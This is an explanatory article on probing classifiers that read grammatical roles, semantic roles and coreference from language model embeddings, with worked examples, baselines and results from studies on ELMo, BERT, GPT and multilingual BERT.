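# Probing language model embeddings for grammatical role and coreference

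## What is a probe, and what does it look for?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to predict a linguistic label, such as whether a noun is the subject of its clause or whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe does clearly better than chance on sentences outside its training data, the vectors contain something that correlates with the label. Most of the debate about probing is over what that something is. Researchers began probing simple word vectors and translation systems in the mid-2010s, and the method later became a standard way to study large language models.

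An English speaker who reads "The chef chopped the onion before she served it" understands that the chef did the chopping, that the onion was chopped, and that "she" is most likely the chef and "it" the onion. The forms of the nouns don't show any of this, since "chef" and "onion" would look the same if they swapped places.

### From fixed word vectors to contextual embeddings

A language model calculates with numbers, so it first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Older word vectors came from a fixed table with one entry per word type. A word type is a vocabulary item, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. Ignoring capitalization, the chef sentence has nine tokens but only eight types, because "the" occurs twice. A fixed table supplies the same vector for both occurrences.

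Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, explained how this limits a classifier. The verb "put" can be present or past, but a classifier that receives only the word's fixed vector has to assign every "put" the same tense. The same problem applies to grammatical role. "Onion" is an object in the chef sentence and a subject in "The onion rolled off the board", but its vector is the same in both, so no classifier can tell the two roles apart from that vector alone.

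A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a word in its sentence at a given layer, or stage of the network's computation. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, the starting vector for "onion" still comes from a table, usually with some information about position. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token by mixing in weighted portions of other tokens' vectors, a step called attention, and passing the result through a small network. After the first layer, the vector for "onion" can already depend on "chopped", and later layers rework vectors that already carry context. A twelve-layer model therefore yields thirteen vectors per token, counting the starting one, and a researcher can train a separate probe on each.

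Much of the early work concerns three models, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, compared with one another:

- ELMo runs two layers of a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, over the text in both directions.
- BERT is a Transformer of 12 or 24 layers whose main training task is to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.
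- GPT, in the first version, is a 12-layer Transformer that learned to predict each next word from the words before it.

A probe can find different information depending on whether the model uses context from one direction or both. In a GPT-style model, the vector for "chef" depends only on "The chef", so it cannot reflect whether the sentence continues "chopped the onion" or "was chopped out of the photograph". The vectors for later words, such as "chopped" and "she", can draw on "chef". In BERT, a word's vector can draw on the words both before and after it. Most of today's large language models follow the GPT pattern, so a result on BERT does not carry over to them exactly.

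### Grammatical role and semantic role

Grammatical role is the function of a noun in its clause, mainly subject or object. "Chef" is the subject of "chopped" and "onion" is its object. In the second clause, the pronoun "she" is the subject of "served" and "it" is the object.

Many linguists record such facts as dependency relations, which are labelled links from a word to the word it depends on, called its head. "Chef" depends on "chopped" as nominal subject (nsubj), and "onion" depends on "chopped" as object. "Served" also depends on "chopped", because its clause modifies the chopping. Every word has exactly one head except the main verb, which is the root, and the links form a tree.

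Semantic role is a matter of who did what to whom. In the example that Tenney and colleagues give, "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent, the one who pushes, and John is the patient, the one who undergoes the push. The chef sentence has two such events:

| Expression | Head verb | Grammatical role | Semantic role | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the chef | chopped | subject | agent, the one who chops | the cook |
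| the onion | chopped | object | patient, the thing chopped | the vegetable |
| she | served | subject | agent, the one who serves | the cook |
| it | served | object | patient, the thing served | the vegetable |

The two middle columns match row by row, as they usually do in active sentences about actions. They differ in passive sentences. In "The onion was chopped by the chef", the onion is the subject, but it undergoes the chopping and the chef does it. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates grammar in many languages under one scheme, reflects this difference in its labels. Its *nsubj* guideline first describes the nominal subject as the more agent-like participant in the clause, then extends the label to passive subjects, which are typically not agents. For languages with a regular passive, it recommends a separate subtype, nsubj:pass. In "Clinton defeated Dole", Clinton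 is nsubj, and in "Dole was defeated by Clinton", Dole is nsubj:pass. Some sentences have a subject but no action, such as "The car is red", where "car" is the subject.

This distinction matters for probing because a classifier that finds subjects in ordinary active text may be picking out agents, animate nouns, or the noun before the verb. Its score on active sentences would be about the same whichever of these it used.

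### Mentions and coreference

A mention is a word or phrase that refers to something. Coreference is the relation between mentions that refer to the same thing. The chef sentence has four mentions, "the chef", "the onion", "she" and "it", which make six possible pairs. On the natural reading, two pairs corefer ("the chef" and "she", "the onion" and "it") and the other four do not.

Coreference is harder to study than grammatical role. A dependency relation stays inside one sentence, and word order or word form often reveals it. Coreferring mentions can be paragraphs apart and share no words, as with Tenney and colleagues' example of "Obama" and "the former president". Linking them sometimes requires knowledge of the world. The chef sentence is an easy case because a classifier could match "she" to the chef and "it" to the onion from animacy alone.

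### Where the labels come from

Training a probe takes thousands of examples with known answers, which researchers get from corpora that linguists have annotated. A treebank is a corpus in which each sentence has a syntactic analysis. The Penn Treebank, the classic one for English, divides sentences into nested phrases, which researchers often convert into dependency relations by rule. Universal Dependencies supplies dependency relations directly. It grew from 122 treebanks in 71 languages in version 2.2 (July 2018) to 339 treebanks in 186 languages in version 2.17 (November 2025), according to the project's *Download UD treebanks* page. Version 2.18, released in May 2026, holds about 2.3 million sentences (Universal Dependencies, 2026).

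The usual English source of coreference data is OntoNotes, a corpus of news, telephone conversation, weblogs and other genres. It follows the Penn Treebank for syntax and its companion, PropBank, for semantic roles, and adds coreference and word senses, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue entry for *OntoNotes Release 1.0*. Its English part has 3,493 documents and 1.6 million words with coreference annotation, according to *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021). The annotators marked only mentions that corefer, so Tenney and colleagues created negative examples from every pair of mentions that the annotators had not linked. In the chef sentence, this would produce the four negative pairs.

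Tenney and colleagues took their coreference and semantic-role labels from OntoNotes. OntoNotes has no dependency annotation, so they took their dependency labels from the English Web Treebank, a part of Universal Dependencies. In such a study, a difference between a model's dependency and coreference scores is therefore partly due to differences in the texts and label sets. Comparing models or layers on one task is safer than comparing tasks with each other.

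Researchers still use these labels to study newer models. Matsuda and Asahara used 33 Universal Dependencies languages to track how syntactic ability developed across 24 stages in the training of OLMo-2, an openly released language model (in *Proceedings of the Ninth Workshop on Universal Dependencies (UDW 2026)*, edited by Çöltekin and Dobrovoljc). Their method, "LoRA probing", trains a small set of extra weights inside the model to carry out parsing instructions. This is a looser form of probing than the classic probe, which leaves the model unchanged.

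### Freezing the model and training the classifier

In the classic design, a researcher runs annotated sentences through the model, stores the embedding of each word at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict the annotation from the stored embeddings. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences that were not used to train it.

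The simplest classifier is linear. If *h* is the embedding of "onion" at some layer, the probe computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, *b* is a list with one number per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the correct labels receive high probability. With two labels, subject and object, and the 768-number vectors of the smaller BERT, the probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers, against roughly 110 million in the model. A coreference probe works on the same principle but takes the embeddings of two mentions and answers yes or no. Researchers also use larger probes with intermediate layers of their own.

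Köhn's 2015 study is among the first to fit this description, although it still used fixed vectors. Köhn trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single words in seven languages to predict part of speech, dependency relation label, case, tense and other properties. Köhn compared the accuracies with two reference points. The lower one was the score from always choosing the most common label. The upper one was the score from giving each word type its own most frequent label, which is roughly the best that any method without context can do. The better vectors came close to the upper reference point on every task. Much of grammatical role is therefore predictable from the word alone, so a probe on contextual embeddings has to beat the upper reference point before its score is evidence that the embeddings capture context.

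Several studies with the same basic design followed the next year. Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal states of a translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) examined semantic roles in vectors for whole sentences. Every sentence in its role test contained the word "school", sometimes as agent and sometimes as patient, in both active and passive sentences, so the word's presence did not reveal its role. Classifiers on averaged word vectors scored about 48 percent, which is chance level, as expected, since "the school hired the professor" and "the professor hired the school" have identical averages. A classifier on Skip-Thought vectors, which a recurrent network computes from the words in order, reached 91 percent. Ettinger and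 colleagues cautioned that a rule of thumb about word order could plausibly produce this result because the sentences were so simple.

The use of "probe" to mean a classifier at each layer owes much to Alain and Bengio's 2016 study of image recognition, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers because the probes take measurements at many places in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block measured. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, so the error fell because the network had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use more and more easily. In a language model, this limit on information applies to a layer as a whole. A probe for grammatical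 role usually receives the embeddings of only one or two words, and those can gain information from the rest of the sentence as they pass through the layers.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, used probes to try to find out how a network arrives at its answer, a more ambitious aim than showing that some property is readable. They trained recurrent networks to solve arithmetic problems written in words, such as "( eight minus ( five plus two ) )", and asked which of two procedures the networks followed. One finishes the inner bracket first, so its current result after "five" is 5. The other keeps a running total, which is 3 at the same point. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict such intermediate values from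 the network's state at each step, and the results fitted the running total better.

### From "predicts" to "represents" to "uses"

Suppose a probe on the eighth layer of BERT labels "onion" as an object, and does as well on thousands of other nouns. The probe's ability to predict the role is a measurement. It is an interpretation to say that the model represents the role, and a claim about cause and effect to say that the model uses it, for example in choosing the words it predicts. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early studies largely took this last claim for granted and used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them exactly.

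Both steps can fail. The probe may have learned from its training examples that onions are usually objects. Researchers test for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random. The probe may instead rely on a cue such as position after a verb. A good score at some layer also need not reflect anything that the network has learned. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits cut the probes' error from 8 percent to 2 percent before any training. Even when an embedding does hold the grammatical role, later layers may not use it. The probe is trained separately from the model, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's answer to the model's output.

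Current practice requires stronger evidence that a model uses information than that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, accepts a probe as evidence that information is present if the study includes suitable controls. To show that the model uses the information, it calls for an intervention, in which researchers change the embedding and check whether the model's output changes too. The survey also says that low accuracy is not proper evidence that information is absent from the network's state, as Hupkes and colleagues had suggested, since the information may be there in a form that the chosen classifier is too simple to extract.

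## How is a probe trained to read roles and referent links?

Training a probe is ordinary supervised learning, but small details can affect the probe's score. With the same language model, using a different piece of a split word can change the score by tens of points.

### From annotated sentences to labelled vectors

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. They ran sentences from Universal Dependencies treebanks through each model and kept the embeddings of nouns that were the subject or object of a transitive verb (one that has an object). They trained a separate probe for every layer, and another on the fixed word vectors that enter the model before it adds position information.

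Treebanks have no label for "transitive subject", so researchers have to derive it by rule. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou et al., 2021), an earlier study with the same design on 24 languages, counted a noun as an object if it depended on a verb through an object relation, and as a transitive subject if it depended on a verb as nsubj and that verb also had an object. The study left out pronouns, and it kept passive subjects out of the training data because they would confuse grammatical role with agency. In "The chef chopped the onion before she served it", these rules produce two examples, "chef" as subject and "onion" as object, and skip "she" and "it". A high score on such a task is therefore evidence about nouns in active transitive clauses, but little evidence about other subjects and objects.

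The next step is to match the labels to the model's vectors. Language models split many words into pieces and compute a vector for each piece, but the treebank has one label for the whole word. For example, Tenney and colleagues show "pineapples" split into "pinea" and "pples". Software can align the two versions of the text character by character, but the researcher still has to choose how to represent the whole word as a vector. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses the last piece's vector. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average of all the pieces' vectors.

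Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, measured how much the choice of subword piece matters. Multilingual BERT splits about 14 percent of English words but 67 percent of Finnish ones. Their probe for the case of Finnish nouns reached 33.0 percent accuracy with the first piece and 90.7 percent with the last. Finnish marks case at the end of the word, so the last piece usually contains the ending. Case is one of the main signs of grammatical role in such languages, so a researcher who used the first piece could wrongly conclude that the model had little information about grammatical role. In GPT-style models, the first piece has a further drawback because its vector cannot depend on the pieces that follow.

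Researchers also have to deal with unequal numbers of examples for each label. If nine nouns in ten were subjects, a probe could score 90 percent by always choosing "subject". The 2022 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues avoided this by training on 864 subjects and 864 objects, so a constant answer would be right half the time. The alternative is to keep every example and count errors on the rarer label more heavily. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) weights each label by the inverse of its frequency when training its probes. With nine subjects for every object, an error on an object would count nine times as much as an error on a subject.

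### A worked example

With only two labels, the softmax probe from the previous section reduces to a simpler form. It needs one list of weights, *w*, and one extra number, *b*, called the bias. The probability that a noun with embedding *h* is a subject is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ turns this score into a probability. A score of zero gives 0.5, positive scores favour "subject" and negative scores favour "object".

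Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that partway through training the probe had weights (2, −2) and no bias. The word "chef" appears once as a subject and once as an object:

| Sentence | Embedding of "chef" | Score | Probability of "subject" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | (0.9, 0.2) | 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The critic praised the chef | (0.1, 0.8) | 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

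The last column shows the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In the first sentence the correct label is "subject", so the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. In the second it is "object", which has probability 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, so the loss is the same. The loss is much larger when the probe is confident and wrong. If the second "chef" had been a subject, the loss would have been −ln 0.20, or about 1.61.

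Training consists of many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the average loss. For this kind of probe, each example contributes a change equal to its embedding multiplied by the probe's error, which is the correct answer (1 for subject, 0 for object) minus *p*. The errors here are about 0.20 and −0.20. Averaging the two contributions gives (0.08, −0.06), so a full step would change the weights to about (2.08, −2.06) and lower the average loss from 0.220 to 0.211.

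If "chef" had one fixed vector, the probe could do no better than to assign a probability of 0.5 in both sentences, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training could continue almost indefinitely on these two examples. Doubling the weights to (4, −4) would cut the loss to about 0.06 without changing either decision. On real data, such growing confidence can mean that the probe is fitting accidental patterns in the training set. Researchers limit this by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. Liu and colleagues, for instance, allowed up to 50 passes through the data but ended training sooner if the results stopped improving.

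### Testing on held-out text

If "onion" had the embedding (0.6, 0.5) in a held-out sentence, the probe with weights (2, −2) would give it a score of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55, narrowly labeling it a subject. The probe's accuracy is the proportion of its labels that are correct.

Most studies divide the corpus into three parts. With the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, researchers usually train on sections 2 to 21, use section 22 for development and test on section 23, as Vigneaux and colleagues do. The development part is for comparing settings, such as the layer or the size of the probe. If researchers chose settings on the test part, they would tend to pick ones that scored well there by chance, and the reported score would be too high.

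Small datasets make this harder to avoid. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) examined sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is to leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. They trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-4 families to pick the right person. They used the same kind of classifier as in the worked example and gave it the embeddings of the two names, the verb "leave", or some combination of these. With only 48 items, they trained on 47 and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for every item. The main score they report for each model is the best from any layer and any combination of words. They acknowledge that this selection makes the score optimistic, and they ran a separate check to limit the problem.

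Holding out sentences does not rule out the memorization that control tasks measure, because the same word, such as "chef", may occur in both the training and the test text.

### Probes with a hidden layer

A linear probe adds up separate contributions from each number in the embedding, so it cannot read a label that depends on how two of them combine. Suppose one number records whether a noun comes before the verb and another records whether the clause is passive. The agent comes before the verb in an active clause and after it in a passive one, so no weighted sum of the two numbers identifies the agent.

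A probe with one hidden layer can solve this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)),

leaving out the bias terms. The matrix *W*₁ turns the embedding into a list of intermediate values, called hidden units. The function *g* replaces negative values with zero, and *W*₂ turns the result into one score per label. Without *g*, the two matrices would collapse into one and the probe would be linear again. This design is a small multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

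The hidden layer makes the probe much larger. The 2022 probe by Papadimitriou and colleagues had 64 hidden units. With BERT's 768-number vectors, that gives about 49,000 parameters, compared with 769 for a two-label linear probe. They trained it on 1,728 examples. The control-task debate is about whether a probe this large reads the role from the embedding or learns to compute it.

### Why a link needs two vectors

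A probe can predict a label such as "subject" from one word's embedding, but it needs the embeddings of both words to predict a link between them. In the chef sentence, "it" corefers with "the onion" but not with "the chef". A probe that received only the embedding of "it" would have to give the same answer for both pairs, because its input would be the same. The same is true of dependency relations, since "onion" depends on "chopped" and not on "served".

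Concatenating the two embeddings, or placing them end to end in one long vector, does not solve the problem for a linear probe. Its score would be one amount for the first mention plus another for the second. Take the pairs chef–she and onion–it, which corefer, and chef–it and onion–she, which do not. Both sets contain the same four mentions in the same positions, so their scores must have the same total. That total would have to be positive for the coreferring pairs and negative for the others, which is impossible, so the probe needs some way to compare the mentions with each other.

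One solution is a bilinear probe, which computes

score(*a*, *b*) = *h*ₐᵀ *A* *h*_b.

This formula multiplies every number in one embedding by every number in the other, weights each product by an entry of the matrix *A*, and adds everything up. If one position in the embeddings were +1 for animate things and −1 for inanimate things, the product of the two values at that position would be +1 for chef–she and onion–it and −1 for chef–it and onion–she. The probe is larger as a result, with almost 590,000 weights in *A* for 768-number embeddings.

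Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe to find the head of each word. For "onion", the probe scores every word in the sentence as a possible head, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They also tested MLPs that receive both words' embeddings together, since a hidden layer can learn to compare them.

Liu and colleagues kept the probe linear but gave it more input: the two embeddings and a third vector made by multiplying them element by element. They distinguished arc prediction, where the probe predicts whether two words are linked, from arc classification, where it predicts the relation between two words known to be linked. For arc prediction, they created one false pair for each true one. For dependencies, they replaced the head with a random word from the sentence, and for coreference, they replaced the earlier mention with an earlier mention of something else.

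### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues (2019) replaced this variety of probes with a single design called edge probing. An edge is a label on one span of text or on a pair of spans. A part of speech is an edge on one word, a dependency relation is an edge on a word and its head, and coreference is an edge on two mentions. Because the classifier has the same form for every task, differences in score cannot come from the probe design.

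The researcher supplies the spans, and the probe predicts only the label. For example, in "Atmosphere is always fun", the probe receives "atmosphere" and its head "fun" and should predict the label nsubj. This task corresponds to Liu and colleagues' arc classification and is easier than Hewitt and Liang's task, in which the probe must find the head itself.

The calculation has four stages:

1. **Projection.** A linear map shortens every embedding to 256 numbers. The two spans have separate maps, so the probe can extract different information from, say, a verb and its object.
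2. **Attention pooling.** A span may contain several words, but the classifier needs a vector of fixed length. The probe computes a score for each word in the span, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the words' vectors. If "the" scored 0 and "onion" scored 2, the vector for "the onion" would be 12 percent "the" and 88 percent "onion".
3. **Concatenation.** The probe joins the vectors for the two spans end to end. For tasks with one span, it uses that vector alone.
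4. **Classification.** A two-layer MLP processes the joined vector, and a sigmoid output gives a separate probability for each possible label.

The pooling method comes from *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017), which used it to let a coreference system find the most important word in a phrase. In edge probing, the classifier receives only the pooled vectors of the given spans, so anything it can tell about the rest of the sentence must already be in those spans' embeddings. This restriction makes a good score informative, because a probe that received the whole sentence could work out the syntax by itself.

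With separate sigmoids, the probe makes a yes/no decision for each label instead of choosing among them. Training minimises the cross-entropy of all these decisions together. Tenney and colleagues preferred this to a softmax because it let them analyse each label independently. The choice also affects how they score the probe, because their dependency task has 49 labels and a probe that output no for all of them would still get 48 of 49 decisions right, or 98 percent.

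They therefore report the F1 score, which ignores correct noes. Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true labels that it finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A probe that always predicts "no" finds none of the true labels, so its F1 is zero. Tenney and colleagues compute a single F1 over all decisions in a task, so frequent relations affect the score more than rare ones.

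### Mixing the layers

A probe on one layer can miss information that is easier to read at another. Tenney and colleagues therefore let the probe learn a mixture of layers, following Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that introduced ELMo. For each word, the mixed embedding is

*e* = γ(*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s*_L*h*_L),

where *h*₀ is the vector before any context, *h*₁ to *h*_L are the vectors from the model's layers, and γ scales the result. The weights *s* come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the probe. For the 12-layer BERT, this adds only 14 numbers, and every word in the dataset shares the same mixture.

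For GPT and BERT, Tenney and colleagues found that this mixing method scored one to three F1 points higher on average than concatenating the top layer and the context-free vector. They attributed the gain to useful information in the middle layers. A mixed score therefore measures what the probe can read from the model as a whole, but does not identify which layer the information came from. The mix always includes some of the context-free word vector.

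### Coreference as a yes/no question

Edge probing treats coreference as a true-or-false question about two given mentions, and every unlinked pair counts as false. On OntoNotes this yields about 248,000 training pairs and 40,000 test pairs. Tenney and colleagues did not balance the true and false pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of each, so their scores are not comparable.

A probe can also raise its F1 more easily by always guessing the most common label in coreference than in dependencies. Tenney and colleagues list two labels for the coreference task, so a correct "false" counts toward F1. A probe that called every pair in the chef sentence false would be correct on four of the six pairs, and its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.67. A coreference score therefore means little without the score of a probe that has no context on the same pairs.

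A system that resolves coreference in raw text has much more to do, because it must also find the mentions. Lee and colleagues start from every possible span. A text of *T* words has *T*(*T* + 1)/2 spans, so the nine-word chef sentence has 45, and only four of them are mentions. Their training documents average 454 words, and a document of that length has more than 100,000 spans. Comparing all pairs of spans would be impractical, so their system considers only spans of up to ten words and discards those unlikely to be mentions.

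For each remaining span, the system picks an earlier span that refers to the same thing or decides that there is none. It scores a possible link by adding three parts: how likely the first span is to be a mention, how likely the second is, and how well the two match. An edge probe deals only with the third part.

The probe's task is easier than a full coreference system's in other ways too. Edge probing works within single sentences, so the probe never has to link mentions that are paragraphs apart. OntoNotes marks only mentions that corefer, so a knife mentioned only once would not appear in any pair, and the probe would never have to identify it as having no partner. The probe's answers can also be inconsistent. It can classify A and B as coreferent, and B and C, but not A and C, while a full system has to sort the mentions into consistent groups.

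### What to compare a score with

Tenney and colleagues designed three baselines to separate the possible sources of a high score. Each changes the probe's input in a different way. The table shows what the vector for "onion" can depend on in each case, with ELMo as the model:

| Input to the probe | Text that can affect the vector for "onion" | Source of the information about context |
|---|---|---|
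| Lexical baseline | onion | none |
| Convolution, one neighbour | the onion before | learned with the probe |
| Convolution, two neighbours | chopped the onion before she | learned with the probe |
| Random-weight encoder | the whole sentence | random weights |
| Full ELMo | the whole sentence | learned in language-model training |

The lexical baseline is the same probe trained on the model's input vectors, before the model mixes in any context. Like Köhn's upper reference point, its score reflects what can be predicted from the words alone. This score can be high in a task with two spans because the probe receives both words, and "chopped" and "onion" together strongly suggest that "onion" is the object. The contribution of context is the difference between this score and the score with contextual vectors. For dependencies, ELMo's F1 rose from 80.4 to 93.9, so most of the score was available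 without context.

Comparison with a random-weight encoder tests whether the model had to learn anything to supply that context. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which in the simplest case rotate a vector without changing its length. These random layers contain nothing learned about English, but they still blend each word with those around it in a way that depends on their order, and a probe can exploit this. The difference in probe scores between the random and the full encoder comes from training. Later researchers ran the same comparison on Transformers. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) reports results for both random and trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and also tests how well simple rules perform on the same data.

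The useful context may also be only the nearest word or two, and the convolution tests this. It replaces the projection stage with a small network that computes each word's vector from the context-free vectors of the word and its neighbours. With two neighbours on each side, the vector for "onion" can depend on "chopped", and a nearby verb is often enough to identify an object. If the full model does better, it is probably using information from farther away.

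Tenney and colleagues found that, averaged over all their tasks, ELMo's learned weights accounted for more than 70 percent of its improvement over the lexical baseline. The convolution with one neighbour on each side closed 72 percent of the same gap, and the one with two neighbours closed 79 percent. These shares overlap because much of what ELMo learned in training is information about nearby words, which a small network can also learn from the annotated examples. The convolution has the advantage of being trained on the labels, whereas ELMo's weights were fixed before the probe was trained. If a convolution matches ELMo, that is therefore evidence that the task needs little distant context, but not that ELMo's embeddings contain no information about it.

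## How well can grammatical roles be read from embeddings?

On ordinary English text, probes label grammatical relations with few errors, and context supplies most of what the words alone leave uncertain. In the edge-probing study by Tenney and colleagues, the 12-layer BERT (BERT-base) reached 95.1 F1 on dependency relations, against 80.1 for the lexical baseline. On core semantic roles it reached 93.6, against 74.9. Core roles are the participants that a verb calls for, such as the agent and patient of "chop". Non-core roles cover additions such as purpose, cause and negation. Each cell of the table gives the lexical baseline first and the score with context second:

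| Model | Dependency relations | Core roles | Non-core roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 80.4 → 93.9 | 73.6 → 92.6 | 75.4 → 84.1 |
| GPT | 77.7 → 94.1 | 65.1 → 92.0 | 73.9 → 84.1 |
| BERT-base | 80.1 → 95.1 | 74.9 → 93.6 | 76.4 → 85.9 |
| BERT-large | 80.2 → 95.4 | 76.3 → 94.6 | 76.9 → 86.9 |

Context closes about three quarters of the gap between BERT-base's lexical baseline and a perfect score for dependencies and core roles, but only about two fifths for non-core roles. Tenney and colleagues point out that core roles are closely tied to syntax. Context helped less when they tested finer properties of the participants, such as whether the one who pushes is aware of pushing. BERT-base gained 7 points over its baseline on one dataset of such properties and 2 on another.

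Much of the useful context is close by. The convolution baseline, with two neighbours on each side, captured 80 to 90 percent of ELMo's performance on dependencies and core roles. ELMo's lead over this baseline is larger when a word is far from its head. In "The chef who had trained in Lyon for several years chopped the onion", eight words separate "chef" from "chopped", so neither is in the other's window. ELMo's F1 on dependency labels was only 7 points lower for words this far apart than for adjacent words, while the scores of the convolution baseline and the random-weight encoder fell rapidly over the same range. Scores on long links are therefore better evidence than the average score that training taught the model something about sentence structure.

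Probes also score highly on this task in languages other than English and on models outside the table. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) gave a small probe the embeddings of a word and its head and had it choose among 36 dependency relations. On RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the probe was right 90.9 percent of the time in English. On the multilingual model XLM-R, it reached 91.4 percent in English, 93.9 percent in Italian and 94.8 percent in Greek.

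### Training on transitive clauses and testing elsewhere

All these probes were tested on the same kind of sentences they were trained on. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes on one kind of noun and tested them on others. They wanted to find out what multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, treats as a subject.

The study's design relies on a difference in how languages mark grammatical roles. Linguists use A for the subject of a transitive verb, O for its object, and S for the subject of a verb without an object. In "The lawyer chased the dog", the lawyer is A and the dog is O. In "The lawyer laughed", the lawyer is S. A language has to distinguish A from O, by word order or by case, so that listeners can tell who chased whom. S is the only participant, so it needs no case of its own, and most languages with case give it the same case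 as either A or O.

Nominative-accusative languages treat S like A. English pronouns follow this pattern, as in "she chased him" and "she laughed". Ergative languages treat S like O. If English pronouns were ergative, people would say "she chased him" but "him laughed". Basque is ergative, and Hindi and Urdu are split-ergative, meaning they follow the ergative pattern only in some clauses.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes for 24 languages, using 1,012 A nouns and 1,012 O nouns for each language. They based this number on the Basque treebank, which had the fewest usable examples of any language they wanted to include. They trained one probe per language for each of the model's 13 sets of vectors, or 312 probes in all. The training data included no S nouns, so the probes were never trained to classify them one way or the other.

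The best probes classified A and O nouns with more than 90 percent accuracy in most languages. The probes also labelled most S nouns as A, though less consistently than true A nouns. The gap between S and A was widest in Basque, Hindi and Urdu, where the probes more often labelled S nouns as O. Even in these languages, the probes did not follow a fully ergative pattern. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the many nominative-accusative languages in the model's training data biased its vectors toward that system.

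The Basque result may only show that the probe learned to detect case endings, because intransitive subjects in Basque have the same case as objects. A test across languages is harder to explain this way, because English nouns, for example, have no such endings. Probes trained on ergative and split-ergative languages were again more likely to label S nouns in other languages as objects, by about 11 percentage points in a regression. The evidence is still thin, since it rests on one ergative language and two split-ergative ones. Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also scored low on a measure of how closely S resembled A.

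The probes also transferred between languages on the original task of separating A from O. A probe trained on one language and applied to another without further training averaged 82.6 percent accuracy with vectors from layer 10, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent for several language pairs, and English was neither an unusually good source nor an unusually easy target. Multilingual BERT must therefore arrange subjects and objects in roughly parallel ways across languages.

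### Why the unfamiliar cases say more

The properties that usually go with being a subject in active transitive clauses separate in other sentences:

| Noun | Grammatical subject | Before the verb | Agent | Animate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chef" in "The chef chopped the onion" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "onion" in "The chef chopped the onion" | no | no | no | no |
| "onion" in "The onion was chopped by the chef" | yes | yes | no | no |
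| "chef" in "The chef was praised by the critic" | yes | yes | no | yes |

A probe could classify the first two nouns correctly using any of the four properties. The passive sentences separate grammar and position from agency, and the last row separates agency from animacy. More sentences like the first would make the accuracy figure more precise, but they would not help show which property the probe uses.

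Testing in another language rules out further shortcuts. A probe trained on Basque cannot have memorised which English nouns tend to be subjects. The rule "a noun before the verb is the subject" also fails in Hindi, where both nouns usually come before the verb, although "the first noun is the subject" would still work in many languages. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that this kind of test avoids much of the dispute over powerful probes, because a probe of any size could not have learned from transitive clauses alone how a language treats intransitive subjects.

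The unfamiliar examples showed that the probes had not learned a purely grammatical distinction. The probes gave passive subjects ambiguous scores, even at layers where they separated A and S from O. They were 16 percentage points more likely to classify animate nouns as subjects than inanimate nouns in the same role. They were also 15 points more likely to classify nouns as subjects if they were in the nominative or ergative case, which typically mark agents, than other nouns in the same role.

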